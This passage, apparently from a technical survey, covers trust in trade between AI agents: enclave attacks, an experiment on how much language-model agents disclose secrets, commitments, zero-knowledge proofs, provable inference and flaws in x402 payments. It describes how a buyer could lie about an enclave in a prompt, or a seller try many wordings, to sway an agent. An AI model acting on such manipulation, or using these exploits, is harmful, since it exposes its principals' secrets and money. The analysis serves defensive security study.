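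Other attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes one that worked every time on recent AMD processors, and *Mior* (2026) presents a related attack. *SKYFALL* is another attack on AMD processors. *OTRO* (2026) summarises TDXRay, which targets Intel TDX.

| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | What failed |
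|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Limited physical access | Under €50 | Secrecy of data on Intel and AMD servers |
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Secrecy on Intel and AMD; attestation on Intel |
| DDRop | One brief visit and control of the host's software | $159 in parts | Integrity of memory on Intel and AMD; secrecy and attestation on Intel TDX |
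| Fabricked | Control of the host's firmware and software | None | Secrecy, integrity and attestation on AMD |
| Mior | Control of the host's software | None | Secrecy, integrity and attestation on AMD |
| TDXRay | Control of the host's software | None | Secrecy of prompts on Intel TDX |
| SKYFALL | Privileged software on the host | None | Secrecy of data on AMD |

Forged attestation is the worst of these failures for a seller, because a seller that relied on it would send its secret to the attacker. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from a fully updated Intel machine and could then sign reports for programs running without protection. They could also present another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only method of extracting the root secret behind attestation on AMD's first SEV-SNP processors.

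The TDXRay attack reconstructed language model prompts with over 90% similarity while the memory stayed encrypted. This is directly relevant to trade between agents, because a secret that a language model reads becomes part of its prompt.

Low prices do little to protect against a cheap attack that works repeatedly. A buyer running the enclave on its own server would recover the $159 cost of DDRop's parts by stealing 5,300 three-cent answers. One compromised machine can also expose many others. Chuang and colleagues found that every validator on Secret Network, a blockchain for private contracts, shared one master key, so breaking one machine exposed the whole network's secrets.

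Manufacturers mostly don't promise protection against physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that this type of attack is out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for ruling out a fix. AMD has made at least one exception in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, which lists fixes for a different physical attack as an extra precaution. Chuang and colleagues expect attacks like theirs to remain possible because Intel has indicated that it can't update the memory encryption on existing processors.

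Manufacturers do respond to software attacks. AMD released firmware fixes for Fabricked, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* rates the flaw's severity at 5.9 out of 10. The details became public in April 2026, about eight months after researchers reported it. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) leaves the remedy to developers, who can prevent the leak by following Intel's guidance when writing the software inside the enclave.

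Fixes to TDX's core software can take months to reach users because each cloud provider needs that long to test and install an update, according to *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026). The assessment found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws it describes against Google's customers.

Chuang and colleagues argue that many applications rely on enclaves for protection against physical attacks, which the manufacturers never offered. The manufacturers rely on the data centre to keep attackers away from the hardware, but some blockchain networks admit any machine with a valid attestation, wherever it is. A marketplace that let a buyer host the enclave at home would have the same weakness.

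One remedy is to check where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to provide evidence that a protected virtual machine runs in a known data centre, and Stephenson and colleagues recommend adding such a check. In *TEE Anchor* (2026), organisations vouch for their own machines. A seller could also accept only particular processors it knows are in secure places.

These checks would stop a buyer from using a doctored server of its own, but the seller would again have to trust the data centre. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention that an attacker could still reach the hardware through a rogue technician, by tampering with it during delivery or by legal compulsion. A location check also doesn't stop a cloud host from attacking with software. Two strangers are therefore safest with a host that neither controls and that would lose far more if caught than their secret is worth.

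### Do agents disclose more inside an enclave?

Even a perfect enclave adds value only if the seller's agent is willing to reveal the secret. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested this with ten language models and ten inventions. In each run, a buyer's agent asked for the full technical details, and the model replied as the seller's agent. Claude Opus 4.6, itself one of the ten models, scored how much each reply revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

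In the four situations tested, the seller's agent was told that it was not in an enclave, that it was in one, or that it was in one and had to run an attestation check, which either passed or failed. Each model answered five times for each combination of invention and situation, for 2,000 runs in total. The table shows average scores for seven of the models and for all ten.

| Model | Told no enclave | Told enclave | Check passed | Check failed |
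|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.126 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.318 | 0.444 | 0.356 | 0.105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 |
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |
| All ten models | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 |

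Every model disclosed less after a failed check than when an enclave was claimed but not checked. A passed check had no consistent effect. Seven models disclosed more after it and three disclosed less, including GPT-4o, which revealed nothing in at least half of those runs. The experiment doesn't establish why the effect varied.

GPT-5.2 came closest to the full disclosure that the NDAI model recommends, but it was the least cautious after a failed check, when it still disclosed 44%. When told without evidence that it was in an enclave, it disclosed almost 90%. A dishonest buyer could exploit this by lying about the environment.

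Too much caution also costs both sides money. If an invention's value were proportional to the disclosure score, a selling agent that revealed 46.8% of an invention worth 100 would sell that part for 28 and earn another 10.6 from the rest. The seller would earn 38.7 in total instead of 60, and the buyer would gain 18.7 instead of 40.

The scores are an imperfect measure of trust, because an agent may hold back details in its first reply as a bargaining tactic even if it believes the enclave is secure. Bottazzi and Park also simulated the enclave and the attestation results to save money and time. Repeating the test in a real NDAI enclave would be difficult, because nobody outside it could read the replies to score them. Newer models may behave differently.

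An earlier test used the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances. Language models that could negotiate under NDAI rules formed fewer and weaker alliances and exchanged fewer messages than models negotiating normally. Bottazzi and Park suspected that the models didn't recognise when they were protected, so they ran the 2026 experiment.

A language model learns about its surroundings only from its prompt, which whoever controls the machine may be able to fake. The seller can avoid relying on the model's judgement by having ordinary software verify the attestation before the secret leaves the seller's computer. If the check fails, the agent never receives the secret, so it can't be talked into revealing it. If the check passes, the seller can instruct the agent to disclose everything, though this experiment did not test whether models would reliably follow that instruction.

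## Committing to content and proving facts about it

A seller that can't get a secure enclave, or doesn't trust one, can still commit to specific content before the buyer sees it and prove some facts about that content. The buyer can check both the commitment and the proofs mathematically on its own computer.

A commitment is a short string that fixes a piece of content without revealing it. The seller publishes the string first and "opens" it later by showing the content, and anyone can then check that the two match. A commitment must be hiding, meaning nobody can learn anything about the content from the string, and binding, meaning the seller can't open the same string as different content.

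### Building a commitment

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a string of 256 bits, called its hash. Changing one character of the file gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A seller that publishes the hash of its answer therefore commits itself to that answer.

A plain hash doesn't hide a short answer, though. Suppose the seller has committed to "yes" or "no" on whether the battery factory changed its supplier. The buyer can hash both words and see which result matches, without paying the three cents. A four-digit figure takes at most 10,000 tries, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

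The remedy is to hash the answer together with a long random number *r*:

commitment = hash(*r*, answer).

To open the commitment, the seller reveals both *r* and the answer. Guessing *r* is infeasible if it has 256 random bits. If it has only 20, the buyer needs about a million times as many tries as without *r*, which is still feasible for a yes-or-no answer. The seller also needs a new *r* for each commitment. If it uses the same one twice, opening one commitment lets the buyer guess the answer in the other.

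Torben Pedersen published a different construction in 1991. It uses two public numbers, *g* and *h*, and arithmetic that wraps round at a large prime. The commitment to a number *m* is

*C* = *g*^*m* × *h*^*r*.

For every possible *m* there is some *r* that gives the same *C*, so even unlimited computing power can't recover *m* from *C*. Binding is the weaker property, because anyone who knew which power of *g* equals *h* could open *C* as any number. Multiplying several Pedersen commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their contents, so a seller that has committed to a factory's purchases from each of three suppliers can open the total and keep the three amounts secret.

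### Swaps, dates and sealed bids

In a trade that allows inspection, a commitment stops the seller from showing one text and delivering another. The seller publishes the commitment before the inspection. The buyer's inspecting agent checks that the text it reads matches the commitment, and the principal repeats the check on the file that arrives after payment. An older draft or a report on another factory would fail this check.

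A commitment can also show that a seller knew something by a certain date. A seller that publishes the commitment string somewhere that records the time, such as a public blockchain, can open it months later and prove that it had the answer back then. But a seller can also commit to many answers and open only the one that turns out right. Ten yes-or-no forecasts have 1,024 possible combinations, so a seller that commits to each combination under a different name is sure to have one name with a perfect record. If each commitment costs 10 cents to register, the total is $102.40, which may still be a low price for advertising.

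Agents bidding for a job can use commitments to seal their bids, so that the last bidder can't read the others and undercut them. Everyone commits by one deadline and opens by a later one. Each committed bid should include the bidder's name. Otherwise a rival could copy a commitment without knowing the bid, wait for its owner to open it, and open the copy the same way.

Bidders may also refuse to open their bids. A seller could commit to bids of 3, 4, 5 and 6 cents under four names, wait until its only rival opens a bid of 5.5, and then open just the 5. That earns it 2 cents more than winning with the 3. If every unopened bid forfeits a deposit of 1 cent, the seller loses 3 cents in deposits, which is more than it gains.

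### Opening 60 rows out of 10,000

Opening a single hash of a whole dataset means showing the whole dataset. A Merkle tree lets the seller commit to 10,000 rows with one string and open any of them separately:

1. The seller hashes each row together with its position and its own random number.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until one hash, the root, remains.
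3. It publishes the root.

To open a row, the seller reveals the row, its random number and the hashes the buyer needs to recompute the path up to the root. For 10,000 rows, a path has at most 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, so 60 rows need no more than about 27 kilobytes of hashes. Every row needs its own random number because the path includes the hash of a neighbouring row, and the buyer could otherwise guess that row's contents and check the guess against the hash. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) builds the same kind of tree over the record of a language model's computation, and every entry includes a position and a random number.

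Suppose 5% of the rows are bad and the buyer opens 60 at random. The chance of seeing no bad row is

0.95^60 ≈ 4.6%.

Sampling is much worse at finding rare faults. If 1% of the rows are bad, a sample of 60 rows will miss them all 55% of the time, and the buyer would have to open about 300 to bring that down to 5%. With only ten bad rows in the dataset, it would have to open about 2,600.

The rows to check must be chosen after the commitment, and the seller mustn't control the choice. Calculating the sample from the root itself saves a round of messages, but it lets the seller change one random number, rebuild the tree and look at the new sample until it gets a clean one. If 5% of the rows are bad, this takes about 22 attempts on average with a sample of about 60 rows, and about a billion with a sample of about 400. Alternatively, the buyer and seller can each commit to a random number, open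 both, and use the sum to pick the rows.

The sample also gives the buyer 0.6% of the data for free. A buyer that asks under ten different names collects nearly 6%, unless the seller draws one sample and shows the same 60 rows to everyone.

Even a large sample can't reveal faults that the buyer doesn't recognise. If the seller invented the bad rows and half of them look genuine, the chance of missing the problem rises from 4.6% to 22%. Some faults don't appear in any single row. If the seller made its 10,000 rows by listing 5,000 twice, a sample of 60 contains no repeated pair about 84% of the time. A sample also can't include inconvenient rows that the seller left out before building the tree.

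### Proving a property without showing the content

A zero-knowledge proof convinces the buyer, who acts as the verifier, that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Yao, Barahimi and Ravi (2026), in *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents*, list the three properties it needs. Completeness means an honest prover convinces the verifier of a true statement. Soundness means a dishonest prover almost never convinces the verifier of a false one. Zero knowledge means the verifier could have produced, without the prover's help, a record just like the one it saw.

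Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised a way to do this in the 1980s. Suppose a seller has coloured a map with 20 borders, using three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, and wants to prove that the colouring is valid before selling it.

1. The seller shuffles the colours at random, so that red might become blue, and commits to each country's colour separately.
2. The buyer picks a border.
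3. The seller opens the two countries on either side, and the buyer checks that their colours differ.
4. They repeat this with a new shuffle each time.

The proof is complete because an honest seller passes every round. It is sound because a seller without a valid colouring has at least one bad border, and the buyer has at least a 1 in 20 chance of picking a bad border each round. Such a seller's chance of passing all 200 rounds is therefore at most 0.95^200, or 0.0035%. The proof is zero-knowledge because the buyer sees only two different colours picked at random each round, which it could have picked itself.

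Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson also showed how to turn any claim with an easily checked solution into a colouring puzzle of this kind. Current systems use more efficient translations. In most of them, the seller calculates the buyer's choices by hashing what it has already written, so the two don't need to exchange messages back and forth, and the proof is a single string that anyone can check. The proof should refer to a commitment, or the seller could prove a fact about one file and deliver another. Yao and colleagues link proofs to commitments in this way in a protocol for ranking encrypted documents.

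These proofs work best when a program can test everything the buyer cares about. For example, a buyer that wants a route of less than 500 kilometres through 80 towns needs nothing beyond the proof. Code that passes an agreed test nearly meets this condition. The seller commits to the program and proves that it gives the right output for every test input. The buyer should choose the inputs after the seller commits, because a seller that knew them in advance could commit to a list of stored outputs instead of a working program. Even then, a program that fails on 5% of inputs has a 4.6% chance of passing 60 random tests, as with the dataset.

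### Proving where a record came from

A seller can prove who stated that a factory changed its supplier, even though no program can test whether it did. If a trade registry digitally signs its records, the seller can prove that the record it committed to has the registry's signature, names the factory and is dated last spring, without revealing the rest of the record.

*zk-X509* (2026) applies this idea to the signed certificates that identify people and organisations online. A certificate's signature remains valid after the issuer withdraws the certificate, so somebody must keep a list of withdrawn ones. In this design, a trusted operator keeps the list, and a single owner decides which issuers to accept.

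Most web pages have no signature at all. The encryption that protects web traffic, TLS, does not sign the data it carries, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out. The website and its visitor share the same secret keys, so a visitor could forge a page that looks as authentic as a real one. Proving that a page came from a named website therefore takes a witness, and the survey describes three arrangements:

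- A secure enclave fetches the page and attests to what it received.
- The seller and the witness run the visitor's side of the connection together, so that neither can complete it alone.
- The witness sits between the seller and the website and relays the encrypted traffic.

The website doesn't have to change anything. *πCreds* (2026) reports that several cryptographic versions are already in production. The industry calls all versions "zkTLS", although the enclave ones contain no zero-knowledge proof.

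*VET Your Agent* (2025) describes a version in which the witness is a notary that never sees the readable text. The notary signs a commitment to the whole conversation, and the seller then opens only the passages it wants to show. The seller could show "the factory has changed its supplier" and hide "according to an unconfirmed report". A notary working with the seller could also sign a conversation that never took place, so the buyer should have a say in choosing the notary. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) also proves that a stated program processed the fetched data correctly.

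Agents often reach models and tools through a routing service, which could send a request to a cheaper model without telling the agent. *TrustedARI* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the agent and the router act together as a single client, so that the agent can check that the reply came unaltered from the provider it chose. Hiding each side's part of the request from the other adds 0.19 seconds and 0.58 megabytes. The design assumes that the provider is honest, since proving where content came from doesn't show that the source is reliable. For example, a seller could type a sentence into a public wiki and a minute later prove that it came from there.

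### The cost of proving which model answered

A seller can defraud a buyer by charging for a large model and running a small one, and the buyer usually can't tell from the text. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic remedy in which the provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. Such proofs could also help outsiders audit model providers.

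Until recently, proving a language model's output took far too much computation. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion parameters. It also repeats an estimate that zkLLM (2024) would need 18 days for a 2,000-token reply. That estimate is far too high because it multiplies the time for one pass through the model by 2,000, when one pass can cover a whole finished text. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, February 2026) still called these proofs infeasible for large models.

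Two systems from November 2026 have made that view out of date. One is Anthropic's FlashProve. The other is described in Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, which also gives comparable figures for FlashProve and zkLLM. The slowest recent result in the table comes from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), which used ordinary processors.

| System | Model | Tokens | Hardware | Proving time | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
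| System cited in *DiFR*, 2025 | Llama 2, 7B | 1 | Not given | 2,646 s | 2,646 |
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama 2, 13B | 2,048 | One A100 | 803 s | 0.39 |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, September 2026 | GPT-2 Large | 16 | 32 processor threads | 526 s | 33 |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | 24 × 1,024 | One H100 | 223 s | 0.009 |
| Sable, November 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32B | 4,096 | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 0.023 |

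The systems prove different things. FlashProve keeps the model's weights secret, but by default each proof checks only one token, the most likely next one after a given text. Sable's proof covers every token of the reply, including random sampling and the stopping rule. It isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public. The seller must also run a whole-number version of the model, whose most likely token matches the ordinary version's at 86.3% of positions.

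At a rental price of $2.50 an hour, Sable's proof costs 6.4 cents, about twice the price of a three-cent answer. The buyer then has to download 135 megabytes and spend 19 seconds of processor time checking them. FlashProve looks cheaper, at about 0.8 cents for a 1,024-token request if the chip rents for $3 an hour. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a speed of about 110 tokens a second, so the request takes up one chip for about 9 seconds. But that speed depends on proving 24 requests together, which means waiting nearly four minutes, and running FlashProve still takes 72 to 94 times as much computing per chip as running the model normally.

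Proving time grows more slowly than model size. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which proves facts about how a model was trained, took 15.7 seconds for a 512-token test on the smallest model and 130.6 seconds on one 104 times larger.

A provider can avoid most of the work of a full proof by committing to the whole computation in a Merkle tree and opening only a sample. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12, while a full zkLLM proof for the same model took 388 seconds. However, the openings expose some of the model's weights.

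Song's system hides the weights and works with a provider's normal software, but its sampling can miss problems, as it can with the sampled dataset. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every response and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Even at a setting with a weaker guarantee against cheating, a proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds.

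### The forklift that was an elephant

In an appendix to their proposal for selling secrets inside an enclave, Stephenson and colleagues raise two objections to selling by proof. One is that a buyer may ask for proof of the wrong properties. In their example, a buyer who wants a forklift pays after seeing a valid proof that the seller's product lifts 10,000 pounds on very little gasoline, and receives an elephant. The buyer hadn't thought to ask whether the product drinks 40 gallons of water a day or suffers from emotional neglect. To be safe, the buyer would have to ask a long series of questions and pay for the computation behind every answer.

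One proposal is to let the buyer's agent see the whole good inside an enclave, because the agent needs to know what the good is before it can tell what to ask about it. This method is only as reliable as the enclave's hardware. Some buyers don't need it, such as those buying a map colouring or a delivery route, because they already know what to ask.

Provable inference could offer another reply, without an enclave. The seller could run an agreed model over the secret text, with the buyer's instructions, and prove that the verdict was "buy". The model would read the whole text, so it could notice the elephant. Sable couldn't do this because it treats the prompt as public, but Song's design already hides a provider's own prompts. I would still expect trouble from the seller, who could try thousands of wordings in private and provide a proof only for the one that persuaded the model.

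The other objection is that the proven property can itself be the secret. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, where just the news of a controlled chain reaction would have steered rival programmes away from dead ends. The problem applies equally to cheap answers, since a proof that "the record shows a change of supplier" gives the research agent everything it came to buy.

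A seller can often choose to prove a less revealing property. It could prove that the record comes from the registry and concerns the right factory without revealing the record's contents. A chemist whose process yields 92% could prove only that it yields more than 60%, although a rival that thought 50% was the limit would still learn something. Stephenson and colleagues consider selling coarse facts step by step, but expect this to be very expensive and doubt that it would stop every leak. They again prefer the enclave, which leaks less, although the buyer still learns something from whether its agent decided to buy.

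### Unchanged content can still be false

A commitment shows that content hasn't changed since the seller committed to it, but it doesn't show that the content was ever true. Proofs of origin don't show that content is true either. A valid signature on a mistaken registry entry is still valid, and a large model can be wrong while running exactly as advertised. Song explicitly excludes from the proof's scope whether what a model's outside tools return is true.

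For the patching agent, a proof is worth more than a commitment. An answer was worth 6.8 cents to it in a market where 30% of sellers send noise and the rest are right 80% of the time. If every seller commits to its answer, the value stays at 6.8 cents, because the dishonest sellers commit to their coin tosses. If a seller can prove that its answer came from a model known to be right 80% of the time on such questions, the value rises to 14 cents. So the proof is worth up to 7.2 cents, which just covers one that costs as much as Sable's. Raising the value above 14 cents would take a more accurate model.

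## Exchanging payment for delivery

Suppose the seller has proved that its answer comes from the trade registry, and the research agent is willing to pay three cents for it. One of them still has to go first, which gives the other a chance to cheat. A fair exchange is a trade in which either both sides get what they were promised or neither gets anything.

### Why two strangers need a third party

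Two parties can't guarantee a fair exchange by themselves, however many messages they send. Neither starts with enough information to obtain the other's item, and both must have enough by the end. Each message gives information only to its receiver, so one party will have enough before the other does, and it can then stop sending messages. Agreeing to send at the same moment doesn't help, because a cheat can hold back its own message until the other's arrives.

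Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner proved in 1999 that fair exchange is impossible without a trusted third party. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) showed that even in a synchronous network, where delays have a known limit, no solution exists unless the participants can identify someone they all trust from the start.

A third party makes the exchange simple. In an example from Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, two anonymous people want to reveal their identities to each other simultaneously, so the third party collects both identity cards before passing either one on. It could do the same with a file and a payment, but it would have to take part in every trade. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed an "optimistic" exchange of digital signatures, which they say also works for encrypted data. The third party steps in only when one side cheats or crashes, and either side can force a fair ending without the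 other's cooperation.

### A ledger as the third party

A blockchain can act as the third party because it can hold money under published rules that neither side can change. The usual tool is a hash time-locked contract, a small program that pays whoever reveals the secret behind a given hash before a deadline, and otherwise refunds the buyer:

1. The seller encrypts the answer with a random key. It sends the buyer the encrypted answer and the hash of the key.
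2. The buyer locks three cents in the contract, with a deadline of ten minutes.
3. The seller submits the key. The contract checks it against the hash and pays the seller.
4. The key is now on the public ledger, so the buyer copies it and decrypts the answer.

Anyone can read the key, but it is useless without the encrypted answer. If the seller never submits the key, the buyer gets the three cents back after ten minutes.

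The deadline has to allow for a slow network. If it is too short, an honest seller may send the key too late, and the buyer could end up with both the key and a refund. If it is very long, the seller can leave the buyer's money locked while looking for a better offer.

The contract checks only the key, so the encrypted file could still be worthless. A zero-knowledge contingent payment addresses this by requiring the seller to prove, before the buyer locks any money, that the key behind the hash will decrypt the file into something that passes an agreed test. Bitcoin Core (2016) announced the first such payment on the Bitcoin network. According to Electric Coin Company's *Science Roundup*, Sean Bowe and Greg Maxwell, who invented the method, exchanged the solution to a 16×16 sudoku for 0.1 bitcoin in a live demonstration.

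A sudoku suits this method because a program can check every part of the solution. For the battery factory, the proof could show that the file contains a record signed by the trade registry, but not that the record is true.

### Ranking encrypted documents before buying one

A buyer that wants the most relevant document from several sellers has to compare them before it knows which one to pay for. Yao and colleagues combine that comparison with a contingent payment. They use homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data and get an encrypted result:

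1. The buyer's agent creates a joint key with each seller. Decrypting anything under that key takes both of them.
2. The agent sends its question to the sellers. Each seller picks a document and returns it encrypted.
3. The agent calculates a relevance score and a hash for each document without decrypting it.
4. The agent and each seller decrypt the score and hash together. The seller sees them first and can stop if they would give too much away.
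5. The agent chooses the document with the best score. Its seller encrypts it again with an ordinary key, and proves that this key opens a document with the hash from step 3.
6. The two exchange the key for the payment through a hash time-locked contract.

The proof in step 5 stops a seller from winning the ranking with one document and delivering another. The hash that makes this possible is also the slowest part. The table shows how many seconds the ranking took for three document sizes.

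| Ranking step | 2 bytes | 8 bytes | 32 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating keys | 1.49 | 4.16 | 15.92 |
| Encrypting the document | 0.22 | 0.81 | 3.27 |
| Calculating the score | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Calculating the hash | 6.59 | 22.10 | 86.72 |
| Decrypting the results | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Total | 8.42 | 27.23 | 106.18 |

Thirty-two bytes hold about five English words. Hashing time grew roughly in proportion to document length. If that continued, a 6,000-byte page would take about 4.5 hours to hash, although Yao and colleagues tested nothing near that size. The proof in step 5 took only seconds for documents of up to 80 bytes, after a one-time set-up that can take hours.

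Paying this way is also expensive for small purchases. At the network prices Yao and colleagues used, locking the money cost the buyer 4.8 cents and collecting it cost the seller 2.6 cents, about 7 cents in total. On a three-cent sale, the seller would keep 0.4 cents and the buyer would spend 7.8. Those prices were low, and at the rate the A402 paper assumes for Ethereum, the same two steps would cost about $10. On a public test network, locking the money took an average of 14.3 seconds and collecting it took 10.7, mostly spent waiting for the next block.

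The experiment measures speed and cost, not whether the ranking finds good documents. Yao and colleagues used randomly generated data and a very simple score, the dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers item by item and adds up the results. They mention that a language model could do the scoring instead, but with much more computation. Even a perfect relevance score wouldn't show that a document is true. Sellers also see the question before choosing a document, so they can write one to match it.

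The security analysis assumes that the parties don't collude. This is hard to check between strangers, since one operator can run several competing sellers under different names. Every seller, including those that sell nothing, also learns the buyer's question.

The buyer learns the document's hash before paying, and could work out a short answer such as "yes" or "no" from it. The seller can prevent this by adding a long random string to the document, but in this protocol every extra byte makes the ranking slower.

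### How x402 takes a payment

x402 is much simpler and already carries millions of payments, but it doesn't guarantee a fair exchange. A typical purchase runs as follows:

1. The buyer's agent asks the seller's server for something, such as an answer.
2. The server replies with the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", and states the price, the currency and the address to pay.
3. The agent signs an authorisation for that payment and repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
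4. The server forwards the authorisation to a facilitator, which should check the signature, the amount, the expiry time and the buyer's balance.
5. The server does the work.
6. The facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
7. When the payment is final, the server sends the result.

The check in step 4 doesn't reserve any money. If the authorisation expires or the buyer spends the money elsewhere before step 6, the seller won't be paid for work it has already done. After step 6, the server can crash or not reply, and the buyer won't receive what it paid for.

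*When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that card payments also separate approval from payment. But a card issuer places a hold on the customer's money, which gives the merchant some assurance while it prepares the order, and the customer can dispute the charge later. x402 has no hold, and a payment on the blockchain is effectively irreversible.

Some sellers send the result immediately after step 4. The buyer then doesn't have to wait for the blockchain, but the seller has nothing left to withhold if the payment fails.

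### What security researchers found

Wang and colleagues tested 15 facilitators, which together handled 99% of the x402 transactions they observed and served more than 60,000 sellers. They wrote eight rules that a safe facilitator should follow, such as reporting a payment as settled only if it really is. All 15 broke at least one rule, and the team counted 49 violations. From these they identified 31 vulnerabilities:

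| What could go wrong | Facilitators affected | Confirmed by a direct test |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer gets something without paying | 12 | 2 |
| An attacker takes the facilitator's own money | 1 | 1 |
| An attacker makes the facilitator pay for unrelated computation | 3 | 3 |
| Failed payments use up the facilitator's resources and disrupt its service | 15 | 0 |

The researchers classed the other 25 as high risk because a full test could have harmed sellers or interrupted a live service. Whether a buyer can get something for free often depends on when the seller releases it. One of Coinbase's official software kits for sellers released the result after the facilitator's check, even if the payment later failed.

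Wang and colleagues privately reported the problems to 14 of the 15 operators in January 2026. By 6 February, Coinbase, PayAI and Mogami had together confirmed six distinct vulnerabilities and fixed some. A flaw at one large facilitator can affect many sellers, since about 93% of the sellers in the blockchain data used only one facilitator.

In the same data, 1.99% of attempted x402 payments on Base failed between October and late December 2025. If a seller always delivered before payment and lost the same share, it would lose an average of 0.06 cents on each three-cent sale. But 57 senders caused more than a million of the failures, which could mean abuse or software that kept retrying. Because failures can be this concentrated, a seller could lose very little for months and then a great deal in one day.

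The second study, *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, examined Coinbase's official software kits in four programming languages, tested a live service that charges by the token, and surveyed 24,875 listed resources. It traces one flaw to the protocol itself. The buyer's signature fixes the seller, the amount and the expiry time, but not the item, and none of the four kits reliably checked that a payment was for the item requested. A payment for one three-cent answer could therefore unlock a different one at the same price. The seller still gets its three cents, but may release something the buyer wasn't supposed to have. Of 868 hosts in the survey, 331 listed several items at the same price and so might be exposed, but the survey didn't measure how many had been attacked.

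Other flaws let buyers take more than they paid for. In 6% of trial rounds with many simultaneous requests, one payment produced two deliveries. In one test of the service that charges by the token, the seller delivered output worth 4.7 cents but collected only 0.1 cents. The researchers ran these tests with their own accounts and reported the flaws to Coinbase in November 2025 and to the service's operator, Thirdweb, in January 2026. A partial fix for duplicate deliveries on the Solana blockchain followed in March.

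The study proposes several repairs:

- Include a hash of the whole request in the buyer's signature, so that the payment works for only one item.
- Have the facilitator mark a payment as "in use" the first time it sees it, and reject any copy.
- Hold back the result until the payment is final.
- When the price isn't known in advance, put the maximum in escrow, then charge the actual amount and refund the rest.
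- For long outputs, collect payment every thousand tokens or so and stop if a payment fails.

No attack succeeded in 500 trials against a combination of spending limits, adjusted prices and regular payments. The combination added 28 milliseconds to a typical one-second request. It doesn't fix the flaw that lets a payment unlock a different item. Fixing that flaw requires changing what the buyer signs.

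Charging by the visible token also has a problem that secure payment can't solve. A model may do a lot of hidden reasoning before it writes a short answer, and the seller pays for all of it. Suppose the same visible answer can cost the seller from 1 to 9 cents. A price based only on the visible text must be the same in every case. At 1 cent, the seller may recover only a ninth of its costs, and at 9 cents, some buyers pay nine times what their answer cost. The best compromise is 3 cents, which can be wrong by a factor of three either way. In general, if the highest possible cost is *k* times the lowest, no such price can keep both errors below a factor of √*k*. The seller can avoid this by charging for the hidden reasoning too, but the buyer then needs a way to verify how much there was.

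### A402's repair

x402 sends every payment to the blockchain. A payment channel avoids most of this. The buyer locks up $100 once, and the two sides then sign updated balances between themselves, such as $90 for the buyer and $10 for the seller. Only the opening and the final balance go on the blockchain. If one side submits an old balance, the other has a limited time to submit a newer one.

A channel makes payments cheap, but either the buyer or the seller still has to go first. If the buyer signs the new balance before receiving the answer, the seller can close the channel and keep the money. If the seller answers first, the buyer can refuse to sign. L402, an earlier system for web payments through channels, has the same weakness, according to Li and colleagues' paper on A402.

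A402 ties payment to delivery with an adaptor signature, a signature that stays incomplete until someone adds a secret number. In A402's version, the complete signature is roughly the incomplete one plus the secret. If the incomplete signature is 41 and the secret is 7, the complete signature is 48, and anyone who has seen both signatures can subtract to find the secret. Real signatures use numbers far too large to guess.

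The buyer acts through a "vault", a program in a secure enclave that manages its channels. The seller's service also runs in an enclave. For each request:

1. The vault sets aside the price and sends the request.
2. The seller's enclave runs the service, picks a secret number and encrypts the result with it. It sends the vault the encrypted result and an incomplete signature for the payment.
3. The vault checks the incomplete signature and approves the payment, on condition that the seller reveals the secret.
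4. The seller reveals the secret to the vault and gets paid, and the vault decrypts the result.

If the vault stops responding after step 3, the seller can complete the signature and collect its money on the blockchain. This makes the complete signature public, so the vault can still calculate the secret and open the result. The secret does the same job as the key in a hash time-locked contract. The main difference is that the buyer relies on the seller's enclave, rather than a zero-knowledge proof, to confirm that the encrypted file contains what it ordered.

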